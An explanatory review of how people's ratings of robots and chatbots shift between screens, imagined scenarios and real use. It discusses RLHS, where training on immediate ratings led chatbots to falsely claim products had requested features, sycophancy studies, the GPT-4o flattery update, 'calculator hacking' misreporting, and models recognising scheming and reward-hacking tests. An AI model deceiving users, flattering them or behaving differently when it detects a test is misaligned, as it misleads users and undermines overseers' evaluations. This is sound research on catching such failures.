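Some influences on people's judgments may exist only on screen. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) found that how a robot was introduced and how it behaved changed how much of a mind people thought it had in a virtual setting, but not in a real one. Other influences may be stronger in person. *Too good to be true* (2024) found that people grew suspicious of a robot that offered them a cookie and two dollars to take it. This happened in both settings, but the effect was larger when the robot was in front of them. The money's effect on whether people accepted the offer showed no statistically significant difference between the settings. If each setting strengthens different influences, a reward model trained on ratings of films could weigh them wrongly even though the raters were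 sincere.

### What presence adds

A robot's physical presence has a clearer effect on what people do. In *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* (Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues, 2011), people moved books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video link. They greeted it and cooperated readily in both cases. But when the robot was in the room, they were more likely to carry out an unusual request and kept further away from it.

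The video in this experiment was live, so the robot could respond to people in both settings, and the difference can't be due to watching a recording. The difference also remained when the researchers added three-dimensional information to make the robot's gestures clearer on the screen, so a sharper picture probably wouldn't have removed it.

Bainbridge and colleagues used the unusual request to study trust, but people may also comply because it is awkward to refuse a robot standing next to them. Powers, Kiesler and colleagues (2007) consider a similar explanation in *Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot*, that a nearby robot makes people worry about how they come across. If so, greater compliance doesn't mean that people judge the robot more favourably. Compliance in person shouldn't be treated as the "real" rating and approval on a screen as a less accurate measure of the same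 thing.

However, people often like a robot more when it is in the room with them. *The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) reviewed 33 experiments and found that robots in the room were more persuasive, and made a better impression, than the same robots on video or similar animated characters. People responded to filmed robots and animated characters in much the same way, which suggests that sharing a room with the robot matters more than knowing it has a body. But Li compared the direction of the results rather than pooling their sizes, so the review doesn't show how much a developer should adjust a rating.

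There is some evidence against this explanation too. In *Effect of a Robot on User Perceptions* (Kidd and Breazeal, 2004), people reacted similarly to a real robot whether it was in the room or somewhere else. The review *AI Apology* (2024) describes an experiment in which people trusted both a physical robot and a virtual one more than a map on a screen, with no reported difference between the two robots. The review also found that most studies of apologies by physical robots had used virtual versions, films or written descriptions instead of the robots themselves.

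Novelty could account for some of the effect. Powers and colleagues found that people remembered less of a conversation with a real robot than with a virtual one. According to Kennedy and colleagues, Powers's team suggested that the unfamiliar robot was a distraction. But *The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains*, a study of 100 people solving puzzles, found that people learned more from a robot's advice when it was in the room than when it was on video. If novelty is the main cause, the difference between how people respond to robots on screen and in the room should shrink as they get used to robots, but a single-session experiment can't show whether it does.

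Understanding a robot seems to depend much less on where it is. Robinette, Wagner and Howard's *Assessment of Robot to Human Instruction Conveyance Modalities* tested how well people understood a robot's signals about where to go. The results were similar for virtual, remote and physically present robots in all but one set of conditions. This fits Woods and colleagues' results, since people can see on a screen which direction a robot is approaching from or where it is pointing.

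### Before and after a ride

Researchers can run a version of the same test with driverless cars by questioning people before and after their first ride, but the test is limited because people choose whether to get in.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 out of 100 people accept a ride, and their trust in the car rises from 6 to 8 out of 10. The other 60 refuse, and their trust stays at 3. A survey comparing the two groups after the ride would show a difference of 5 points, though the ride added only 2. Questioning the riders before and after gives the right figure for them, but not for the people who refused, because a ride might reassure those people or confirm their fears.

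Before the ride, people also rate behaviour they imagine rather than the behaviour they later experience. The imagined car may drive much worse than the real one, or it may never brake sharply. And a smooth trip across town doesn't show how passengers would judge a swerve onto the grass.

A recording of the ride would allow a closer comparison. Researchers could recruit people willing to do either task, randomly assign them to ride or watch the recording, and ask both groups about the same bend or hard stop. This would remove the difference in the kinds of people who ride and watch, although the most nervous people would still be missing from both groups. Their absence matters for training because they would probably give up the most speed to avoid a fright.

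### Choosing the viewpoint

Many raters don't see the robot from the viewpoint of a person near it. For *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (2026), 80 people watched overhead films of a robot leading someone. Half the films showed the robot's original behaviour and half showed a counterfactual, something it could have done instead. The viewers rated how competent they believed the person following the robot found it. They were therefore guessing at someone else's reaction, in half the films to behaviour that hadn't happened.

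*Point of View* (2026) describes an experiment that shows the same robot path from above, from the viewpoint of the nearest pedestrian, and from that of the furthest. Developers most often use the view from above to design and tune how robots move among people. The racing game also uses this view, which works well for judging whether a car is on the road. It works much less well for judging how close is too close, because people may judge that differently when the robot is coming towards them.

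Developers can therefore divide their questions between video and live tests. Raters could watch films of a delivery robot and choose which side it should pass on and whether its speed looks reasonable. They could then stand on a pavement while the robot goes past slowly at several distances, and say which distance they would accept.

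## Chatbot advice rated before and after its outcome

People can tell straight away that a robot has passed too close to them, but they may not know whether advice is good until they have acted on it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a chatbot learns from ratings that people give too early.

In one example, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, which gives a very sharp picture. An online shop offers three televisions but doesn't display their features, so the shopper asks the shop's chatbot. The chatbot has a list showing that none of the three has 8K, but it answers that two do. The shopper is pleased, rates the conversation highly and learns the truth only after buying a television.

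The shopper rated a real conversation, but the rating depended on an outcome that hadn't happened yet. They had to imagine owning the television, and most of what they imagined came from the chatbot they were rating. In the earlier cases, real behaviour was the benchmark and a clip or survey question was the substitute. With advice, however, a judgment of a simulated outcome can be more faithful to the real outcome than a judgment of a real conversation.

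### What the shopper expects and what they get

Liang and colleagues score each visit to the shop by how it turns out for the shopper, which they call utility:

- 0 if the shopper buys nothing
- −1 if the product lacks the required feature
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid

In another of their examples, two 8K televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the cheaper one scores 1, and buying the other scores 1,438 ÷ 1,860, or about 0.77.

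They then define two estimates of how good a conversation was. The foresight value, V→, is the utility the shopper expects. The hindsight value, V←, is the utility a world model predicts. Without the paper's time subscripts, the definitions are

V→(z; θ) = average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from b(s | z)

V←(z; θ) = average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from P(s | w)

Here s is the state of the world, such as the televisions' true features, z is the shopper's state of mind after the conversation, and θ is what the shopper wants. EU is the expected utility given all three. The shopper's beliefs about the world are b(s | z), and P(s | w) is the world model's prediction from its own information, w.

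The shopper's state of mind appears in both formulas because it affects what they buy. In the foresight value, it also affects how good they expect the purchase to be, so a chatbot can get a higher rating just by raising the shopper's expectations.

Suppose none of the televisions has 8K. If the chatbot says so, the shopper buys nothing and both values are 0. If it says the cheapest one has 8K, the shopper is 90% sure this is true and buys it. The foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the world model has the features right, the hindsight value is −1. Training on foresight therefore favours the false answer by 0.8, while training on hindsight favours the true one by 1. The chatbot doesn't need to plan any deception, because training reinforces whatever kind of answer gets the higher rating.

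### Simulating the purchase

The remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), delays the rating:

1. A user talks to the chatbot.
2. The user, who may be simulated, decides what to do, such as buying the cheapest television.
3. A world model simulates the outcome, such as whether that television has 8K. Developers can leave the conversation out of its input, so that the chatbot's answers don't affect the prediction.
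4. The rater sees the outcome as well as the conversation, and only then gives a rating.
5. The developers train the chatbot on these ratings.

All the ratings in the training data came from Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, rather than from people. The model also played the customer and served as the world model. As the rater, it compared conversations with two shops' chatbots and picked the shop with the more satisfactory service. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each task and used them to train two smaller models as chatbots.

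They compared this with standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the rating comes straight after the conversation. The table shows results for one of the chatbots, Llama-2-7b, in the shopping task. PPO first trains a reward model on the comparisons, while DPO fits the chatbot to them directly. Ratings and utility both run from −1 to 1.

| Training method | When the rater answered | Satisfaction | Utility |
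|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Since no purchase can score below −1, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated shoppers bought something unsuitable. They would have been better off buying nothing, yet most of them gave the chatbot 5 out of 5. A developer who looked only at satisfaction would conclude that hindsight had made the chatbot much worse.

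Standard training also did more harm with PPO than with DPO. This may be because PPO keeps generating new answers and reinforcing those the reward model scores highly, which gives it more chances to exploit a flawed rating.

Liang and colleagues found the same pattern when another chatbot, Llama-3-8b, recommended restaurants and online courses. Standard training raised immediate satisfaction but lowered utility, while hindsight training raised utility substantially. But all three tasks have the same design, with three options, eight features for each and a requirement that the user can't check, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated tasks would be.

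### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues tested the finished chatbots with 200 people recruited online. Each person got one shopping scenario with a requirement such as 8K resolution. Half used a version of Llama-3-8b trained on immediate ratings, and half used a version trained on hindsight ratings. Participants could ask about the feature, ask about the price or go straight to a decision. The chatbot had generated its replies in advance.

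After deciding, each person rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, the buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
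| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, with the worse one slightly ahead. Afterwards, they rated the better one more than a point higher. For the worse chatbot, which was trained on immediate ratings, people's first ratings also had no significant correlation with how well the chatbot had met their needs (p = 0.47).

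The study used only ten scenarios, so its results depend on ten sets of scripted replies from each chatbot, however many people read them. Participants also earned a flat $1.10 and didn't receive a television, so an economist would call both of their ratings hypothetical. The study compares an imagined purchase whose outcome is unknown with an imagined purchase whose outcome is known. A real buyer who needed 8K would presumably also be unhappy without it, but the study can't show how unhappy.

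The researchers compared the language model's choices with people's in a separate study of ten scenarios, with 30 people judging each. The model picked the same shop as the majority every time, and its actions, such as buying or leaving, matched people's 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten is encouraging but not conclusive, because a model that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match all ten about 6% of the time. The majority choice also doesn't show how much the 30 people disagreed.

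### A wrong but independent simulator

Liang and colleagues argue that RLHS works even if the outcomes come from the chatbot's own flawed world model. The model's errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort them.

This is right for random errors. Suppose the simulator reports the wrong result for 10% of purchases, whatever the product. An unsuitable television then scores an average of 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8 instead of −1. The best suitable one averages 0.8 instead of 1, and buying nothing still scores 0. The order is the same, so the false answer still scores lower than the true one.

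The researchers also tested a less accurate simulator, which lost only a little of the benefit. When Llama-2-7b served as the world model for its own training with PPO, utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the much larger model and −0.71 for immediate ratings.

But an error can do damage even if it doesn't depend on what the chatbot says. Suppose the shop's list doesn't give the resolution of some televisions, and that 20% of these have 8K, but the simulator's figure is 70%. Buying one that would be the cheapest suitable television if it had 8K then scores an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 in the simulator and 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 in reality. The chatbot's advice can't change the simulator's figure, but it affects which television the shopper buys, so training will favour advice that leads to the ones the simulator overrates. An agent that exploits a gap in a simulated wall also gains reward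 from a simulator's error, but the chatbot does so through the shopper's choices.

Leaving the conversation out of the simulator's input stops the chatbot from gaining by misleading the rater about a particular purchase, but the chatbot can still gain by steering people towards purchases that look better in the simulator than they are.

The simulator and the chatbot may also make the same mistake because they learned from the same text. For example, both might take "accepts 8K video" to mean that a television displays 8K, when the television may only shrink the picture to fit its screen. The chatbot would then recommend the television, the simulator would show a successful purchase, and the rater would be satisfied. Hindsight ratings can remove the reward for exaggerating, but they can't correct a mistake that the simulator shares. The test with Llama-2-7b as its own world model is only weak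 evidence here, because the researchers had listed the products' features in a table, which left few facts for both the chatbot and the simulator to get wrong.

A follow-up by the same group, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), offers some reassurance about using a chatbot's own knowledge. The researchers measured how often Llama-3-8b said without grounds that a product had the desired feature. Standard training on immediate ratings raised this from 21% to 85% when the list didn't mention the feature, and from 12% to 68% when the list showed that the product lacked it. They also estimated the model's "internal belief" from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that training had mostly weakened the link between these probabilities and the model's statements, without making the model much more confused about the facts.

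If so, the information needed to simulate outcomes may survive this kind of training. But a simulator that describes outcomes in words also makes statements, and the training might have made those unreliable too. Using a copy of the model from before the training would be safer.

The same study found that literally true but misleading answers, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks, became more harmful after standard training. The estimated loss of utility from such an answer rose from 0.49 to 0.89. A rater who checks each sentence for accuracy could miss this problem, but one who sees the outcome doesn't need to notice how the answer misleads.

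Developers might try to improve a language simulator by asking people which of two described outcomes is more realistic, as Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose for moves in a maze. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) reports that this can make a good simulator worse. Training on such comparisons in the usual way moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes outside the reference set. The problem was the training formula rather than the comparisons, since a formula that accounted for how the judge answers kept the figure to 1.4 points or less.

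### What the simulated outcome leaves out

Raters can consider only the part of the outcome they see. Liang and colleagues describe a shopper who wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models definitely had them, at $770 and $950, but a chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The shopper bought it and would then have learned that it met the requirement. That outcome would not have revealed the cheaper model, so the rater had no reason to mark the chatbot down for the extra $180. The researchers call this partial hindsight. They also tested "oracle" hindsight, in which the rater gets full information. Oracle hindsight made ratings agree with utility, but outside an experiment people rarely learn about every option they passed up.

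Time causes a similar problem. The paper proves that when the simulation covers N steps after the advice, the error in comparing two policies is at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

The discount factor, γ, is how much a reward counts compared with the same reward one step earlier. If each step is a day and γ is 0.99, simulating a month reduces the largest possible error to 74% of what it would be with no simulation, and simulating a year reduces it to about 3%. But a harm that happens in a year then also counts for only about 3% as much as the same harm today. If γ is 0.999, that harm counts for 69% as much, and simulating a year still leaves 69% of the largest possible error. The guarantee is therefore strong only for people who care little about what happens after the simulation ends. Harm from bad career advice or a slow illness can take years to appear, so the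 simulation would have to cover years, and its predictions would probably be worse by then.

The effects of real advice can also look different after a few weeks. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. About three quarters of those who got advice later reported following it. Their well-being was lower than the control group's after the conversation, but no different two to three weeks later. A simulated outcome that ended on the first evening would have made the advice look worse than it turned out to be. In the television example, an early rating made the advice look better, so developers can't assume that early ratings err in the same direction.

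Even a complete and accurate outcome may be a loss that the rater doesn't bear. Reading that a television lacks 8K isn't the same as having spent $1,010 on it. As with generated crashes, a rater can put the outcomes in the right order and still be too lenient about the bad one, which matters when the chatbot is unsure. If p is the chance that a product is suitable, recommending it is worthwhile when

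p × gain > (1 − p) × loss

or, put another way, when p is greater than loss ÷ (gain + loss). If the rater treats a bad purchase as exactly as bad as a good one is good, the chatbot should recommend anything with more than a 50% chance of being suitable. If a real buyer would mind the bad purchase three times as much, the threshold should be 75%. A chatbot trained on the lenient ratings would recommend a television with a 60% chance of having 8K, and the buyer would have preferred to leave without one. Researchers could reduce this error by giving participants some money to shop with and letting them keep what a suitable purchase was worth.

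The error could be larger when the loss falls on someone else. If a landlord asks a chatbot how to keep a tenant's deposit, a rater in the landlord's position might be delighted with the outcome.

### Asking again later

Some recent methods ask raters to consider the future without showing them what happened. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), raters ranked responses both by what the person seeking advice would want now and by what would help them in the longer term. Separating these questions may make raters think harder, but both answers are predictions, so the longer-term ranking still relies on foresight.

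Other methods simulate the user's reaction. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) uses predicted engagement as a reward and describes the model as a useful proxy, "not an oracle for deterministic human behavior". A predicted reaction is closer to an immediate rating than to one given in hindsight, unless the simulation also includes what happens to the user afterwards.

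Some evidence from real use suggests that outcomes change people's ratings. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed feedback on conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions, received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But the share was well below average when there were signs that users had already acted in ways that didn't reflect their values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted. Many of these users expressed regret, and one wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition".

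These were different conversations, not the same ones rated twice. The researchers also relied partly on expressions of regret to identify the users who had acted, which would lower that group's ratings anyway. The comparison fits the idea that people rate advice differently in hindsight, but it is much weaker evidence than the shopping experiment.

In the same data, hindsight didn't help users who had come to hold false beliefs during the conversation. Their ratings stayed above average, even though some had ended relationships or lost money. Most still held the beliefs. Living through an outcome corrects a rating only if the person recognises that something went wrong. A simulated outcome could do better in such cases because it can include an explicit statement that the belief was false, provided that the statement is correct and the rater accepts it.

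Real outcomes also involve luck, so someone who follows sensible advice and gets a bad result may blame the adviser. A simulator can run the same decision many times and reward the chatbot for the average result, which nobody can do with a real purchase.

Nobody in the shopping experiment rated both a simulated outcome and the real one, but developers could collect both ratings for ordinary advice. About 95% of the people in Luettgau and colleagues' trial returned for follow-up after two to three weeks. Developers could ask a group of users to rate a conversation when it ends, again after seeing a simulated outcome, and a third time after experiencing the real one. If the second rating predicted the third better than the first did, developers would have direct evidence that simulated hindsight works for that kind of advice.

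## Chatbots judged from written scenarios and in live use

None of the shoppers in that experiment needed a television. But people do take real problems to chatbots, and some experiments compare how people respond to advice about an imagined quarrel with how they respond to advice about one of their own.

### Someone else's quarrel and one's own

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In two of the paper's experiments, 1,605 people each imagined being in one of four quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Each participant read one reply, which either approved of their imagined behaviour or agreed with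 the forum. They then rated, in that role, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

The first of these experiments (804 people) also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and some people in the second (801) were told that a human had written it. Neither change significantly affected those two ratings.

In the live experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers set up either to flatter or not. The table shows the difference flattery made, in points on a seven-point scale.

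| What people rated | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How right they had been | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Every effect had the same direction in all three experiments and was smallest in the live chat. But for each point that flattery added to the quality rating, willingness to repair fell by about 2.1 points in the first experiment, 1.2 in the second and 1.1 in the live chat. The imagined quarrels in the first experiment therefore greatly overstated the harm relative to the appeal, while those in the second gave nearly the same ratio as the live chat.

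We can also calculate rough averages from the published percentages. After a flattering reply, people rated themselves about equally right whether the quarrel was imagined (5.3 and 5.1) or their own (5.2). After a critical reply, they rated themselves less right in an imagined quarrel (3.3 and 3.6) than in their own (4.2), perhaps because it is easier to accept criticism of something one never did. Willingness to repair was around 5 after criticism in all three experiments, but flattery reduced it more in the imagined quarrels (to 3.7 and 3.9) than in the real ones (to 4.4). A single correction to the imagined answers therefore wouldn't fix both measures.

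The experiments differed in more than realism. People who imagined a quarrel read one fixed reply, while those who discussed a real one had a whole conversation with the chatbot. A crowd had already judged who was wrong in the imagined quarrels, but no outsider had judged the real ones. In the first version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues (2025) say they deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes. These conflicts were also in the past, so some people may have made up their minds, or apologised, long before the experiment.

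Even the live experiment measured intentions, and the researchers didn't check whether people later apologised. Participants wrote letters to the other person, and 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical advice, compared with 50% after flattering advice, though writing a letter for an experiment is easier than sending one. All these figures compare flattery with disapproval, as the researchers had no neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval.

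People preferred the flattering chatbot in both the written scenarios and live use, so a developer could have used the scenarios to predict which chatbot users would rate more highly. But as with the television, ratings given at the end of a conversation, here about the user's own life, were a poor guide to whether the advice had helped.

### What people said they wanted

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries first rated how important it was that a chatbot be factual, safe, creative and so on. They then had 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the person rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Afterwards, they rated the best answer on the same qualities and said how much each had influenced their choice.

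The survey answers correlated only weakly with these later ones. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may be responsible. For example, someone who cares a lot about safety has little chance to show it when asking for a recipe.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared the survey with 29,347 of the rated answers. On average, people had rated the importance of safety at about 80 out of 100, but cautious phrases made almost no difference to an answer's rating (0.05 points out of 100). Length, which the survey hadn't covered, had the largest effect. Answers one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher.

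The mismatch between what people said they wanted and how they rated the models was partly a measurement problem. People didn't see answers with more cautious phrases as safer, so counting those phrases was a poor way to measure safety. The researchers therefore also measured each model's qualities by other participants' opinions of it. On this measure, people who cared more about a quality gave somewhat higher ratings to models that others had found strong on it. The effect disappeared when the researchers deliberately matched people's priorities with the wrong qualities.

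For length, specific requests were more informative than general priorities. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. But none of this information helped much to predict an individual's choices. A statistical model with no information about the person ordered 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. Adding the person's stated priorities didn't detectably improve it, and the most useful personal information added only 0.13 percentage points. Similarly, *Drift* (2025) reports that GPT-4-turbo predicted individual preferences with only about 57% accuracy from people's written descriptions of themselves and of what they wanted.

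Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 participants two years after the original study for *PRISM-X*. When shown their earlier description of an ideal chatbot, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This is some evidence that they hadn't simply invented their wishes for the survey, though people may be inclined to agree with their own words.

The participants then talked to four versions of the Llama model without knowing which was which. They picked a favourite after one reply from each and rated the four conversations at the end.

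| Version | Chosen after one reply | Final rating compared with the generic version (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's PRISM ratings and adapted to the person's own | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's PRISM ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Instructed with a description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

The versions ranked in the same order after a single reply as after a full conversation, which is encouraging for developers who collect ratings of single replies. The version that was given a description of the person was less popular than the generic one. However, it also wrote the shortest replies, which explains much of its low score, and half of the descriptions contained only facts such as age and employment.

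Even within the experiment, people's ratings and rankings of the same four conversations agreed on the favourite only 68.8% of the time, so we shouldn't expect hypothetical judgments to match real ones more closely than that. People's stated preferences matched their behaviour, such as which chatbot they wrote to first or most, in only about 30% to 39% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. Someone may write more to a chatbot because it keeps misunderstanding them, so this mismatch doesn't show that the stated preferences were wrong.

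Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant. Its rankings reproduced the group's overall preferences almost perfectly (r = 0.99), but it picked the individual participant's favourite only 40% of the time, even when it read the same four conversations. A developer could therefore use simulated raters to choose between models for a large population, but would learn little about what any one user wants.

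### Strangers reading the same replies

In PRISM, people rated replies to their own questions, but many raters judge replies to other people's questions. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had 48 people read and rate 100 pairs of replies from PRISM. Their average rating was within half a point of the original users' average (p = 0.82), though the two groups may still have ranked the replies differently.

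Another 46 people heard the same words in a computer-generated voice. They rated the replies about 7 points higher than the original users had, and they agreed with the readers about which reply was better in only 53 of the 100 pairs. Some of this disagreement is noise, since each reply had only about nine raters in each group and many pairs were close. Agreement was higher when preferences were stronger. Still, the disagreement suggests that ratings of written replies may be a poor guide for training a chatbot that speaks.

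### The update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra reward in training. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited the flattery.

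Most of the evidence before the release looked good. The new version did well on OpenAI's stored test questions, including most of those about behaviour. A small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions in ordinary use, also seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had talked to it said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to follow the users' reactions over the testers' impressions.

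The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, early use and feedback had shown that something was wrong. The chatbot was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The users in the A/B test were judging the actual product rather than hypothetical behaviour. Their reactions still misled OpenAI, because a person can like a reply that doesn't help them. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

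The size of the test may also have mattered. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so a harmful conversation that happened to one user in 100,000 each week would affect 5,000 people, and a small test might include none of them. OpenAI doesn't say how much of what it learned that weekend came from having more users and how much from having more time.

The expert testers came closest to noticing the problem, and OpenAI has since decided that concerns like theirs can block a release even when the numbers look good. This seems sensible, but it is based on one case, and we don't know how often testers have had similar concerns about an update that turned out to be fine.

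### Public rankings and written rules

Developers can also ask the public to judge sample replies and use the results to write rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, who ranked sample replies, and compared their views with the company's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Their views largely agreed with the Model Spec. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, adopted some of them, and deferred or rejected others as impractical or contrary to its principles.

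This exercise compared the rankings with a written document, but didn't test whether the same people liked ChatGPT better once it followed the revised rules. Their judgments might differ in live use, because people who rank replies to someone else's question are bystanders, and may well prefer the reply that tells an angry user to apologise. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who were in the user's place, or imagined themselves there, preferred to hear that they were right.

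OpenAI could check this by having the same people chat with versions from before and after a change to the rules, without telling them which was which, much as PRISM-X did with its four models. If they preferred the old version, that wouldn't necessarily mean the new rule was bad. People can sincerely support a rule against flattery and still enjoy being flattered, just as they can approve of a car that protects pedestrians without wanting to ride in it. But OpenAI would know that following the rankings would lower its approval among some users.

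### Whether the released chatbot does the same

Even an accurate judgment of a sample reply is of limited use if the released chatbot rarely writes anything like it. The run through the maze wall has the same problem. For chatbots, developers can measure the mismatch by comparing how often a model misbehaves in tests and in real use.

Many safety tests use questions that someone invented or chose because they tend to cause trouble. Suppose model A misbehaves on 10% of hard questions and 0.1% of ordinary ones, while model B misbehaves on 5% and 0.5%. On a test of only hard questions, B looks twice as safe. But if only one in a thousand questions in live use is hard, A misbehaves about 110 times in 100,000 conversations and B about 505 times.

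Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried an alternative at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then wrote the next reply, and an AI grader checked it for misbehaviour. After release, the same grader checked the new model's real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models.

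They compared these forecasts with ones based on OpenAI's usual "challenging prompts", which are real messages that had caused misbehaviour before. In 13 cases, both methods produced a forecast and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The forecasts from replayed conversations got the direction of the change right in 12 of these cases. Those from challenging prompts got it right in 7, which is about what guessing would achieve.

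Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the replays were no more accurate on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they were more accurate in most categories where the rate changed a lot. Their largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while acting as if it had looked something up. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Someone relying on that forecast would have underestimated the total harm from calculator hacking by a factor of about 21, even if they had judged the seriousness of each case perfectly.

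Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the real one, not from changes in what users asked. If the two systems had matched, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Tools are especially hard to simulate, because a model that edits files or searches the web needs realistic results to respond to. In a separate test on programming work, the researchers gave an AI tool simulator the original records and a copy of the code. Another AI model mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without this help.

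Another weakness of invented tests is that the model may recognise them as tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether each of a set of conversations from several sources was a test. They also measured how often the reasoning it wrote while answering mentioned how someone might be checking its work.

| Source of the conversation | Identified as a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
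| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed real conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims) | almost 100% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a public programming test | 100% | 29% |

A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently, but OpenAI reports that this awareness has influenced the results of some alignment tests. People who rate replies from such a test might therefore be judging behaviour that the model shows mainly when it detects a test. Replayed conversations largely avoid this problem because they began as real ones.

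Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's records, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers using public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tested this with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time.

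All these rates are based on what an AI grader flagged, so they don't show whether users would have objected to the same replies. Each replay also covers only the model's next reply, while the flattery in GPT-4o may have done much of its harm over many conversations. Replays are also poor at finding very rare failures, since a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. To study failures that rare, developers usually still have to invent situations, which a model may recognise as tests, or pick out unusually risky conversations.
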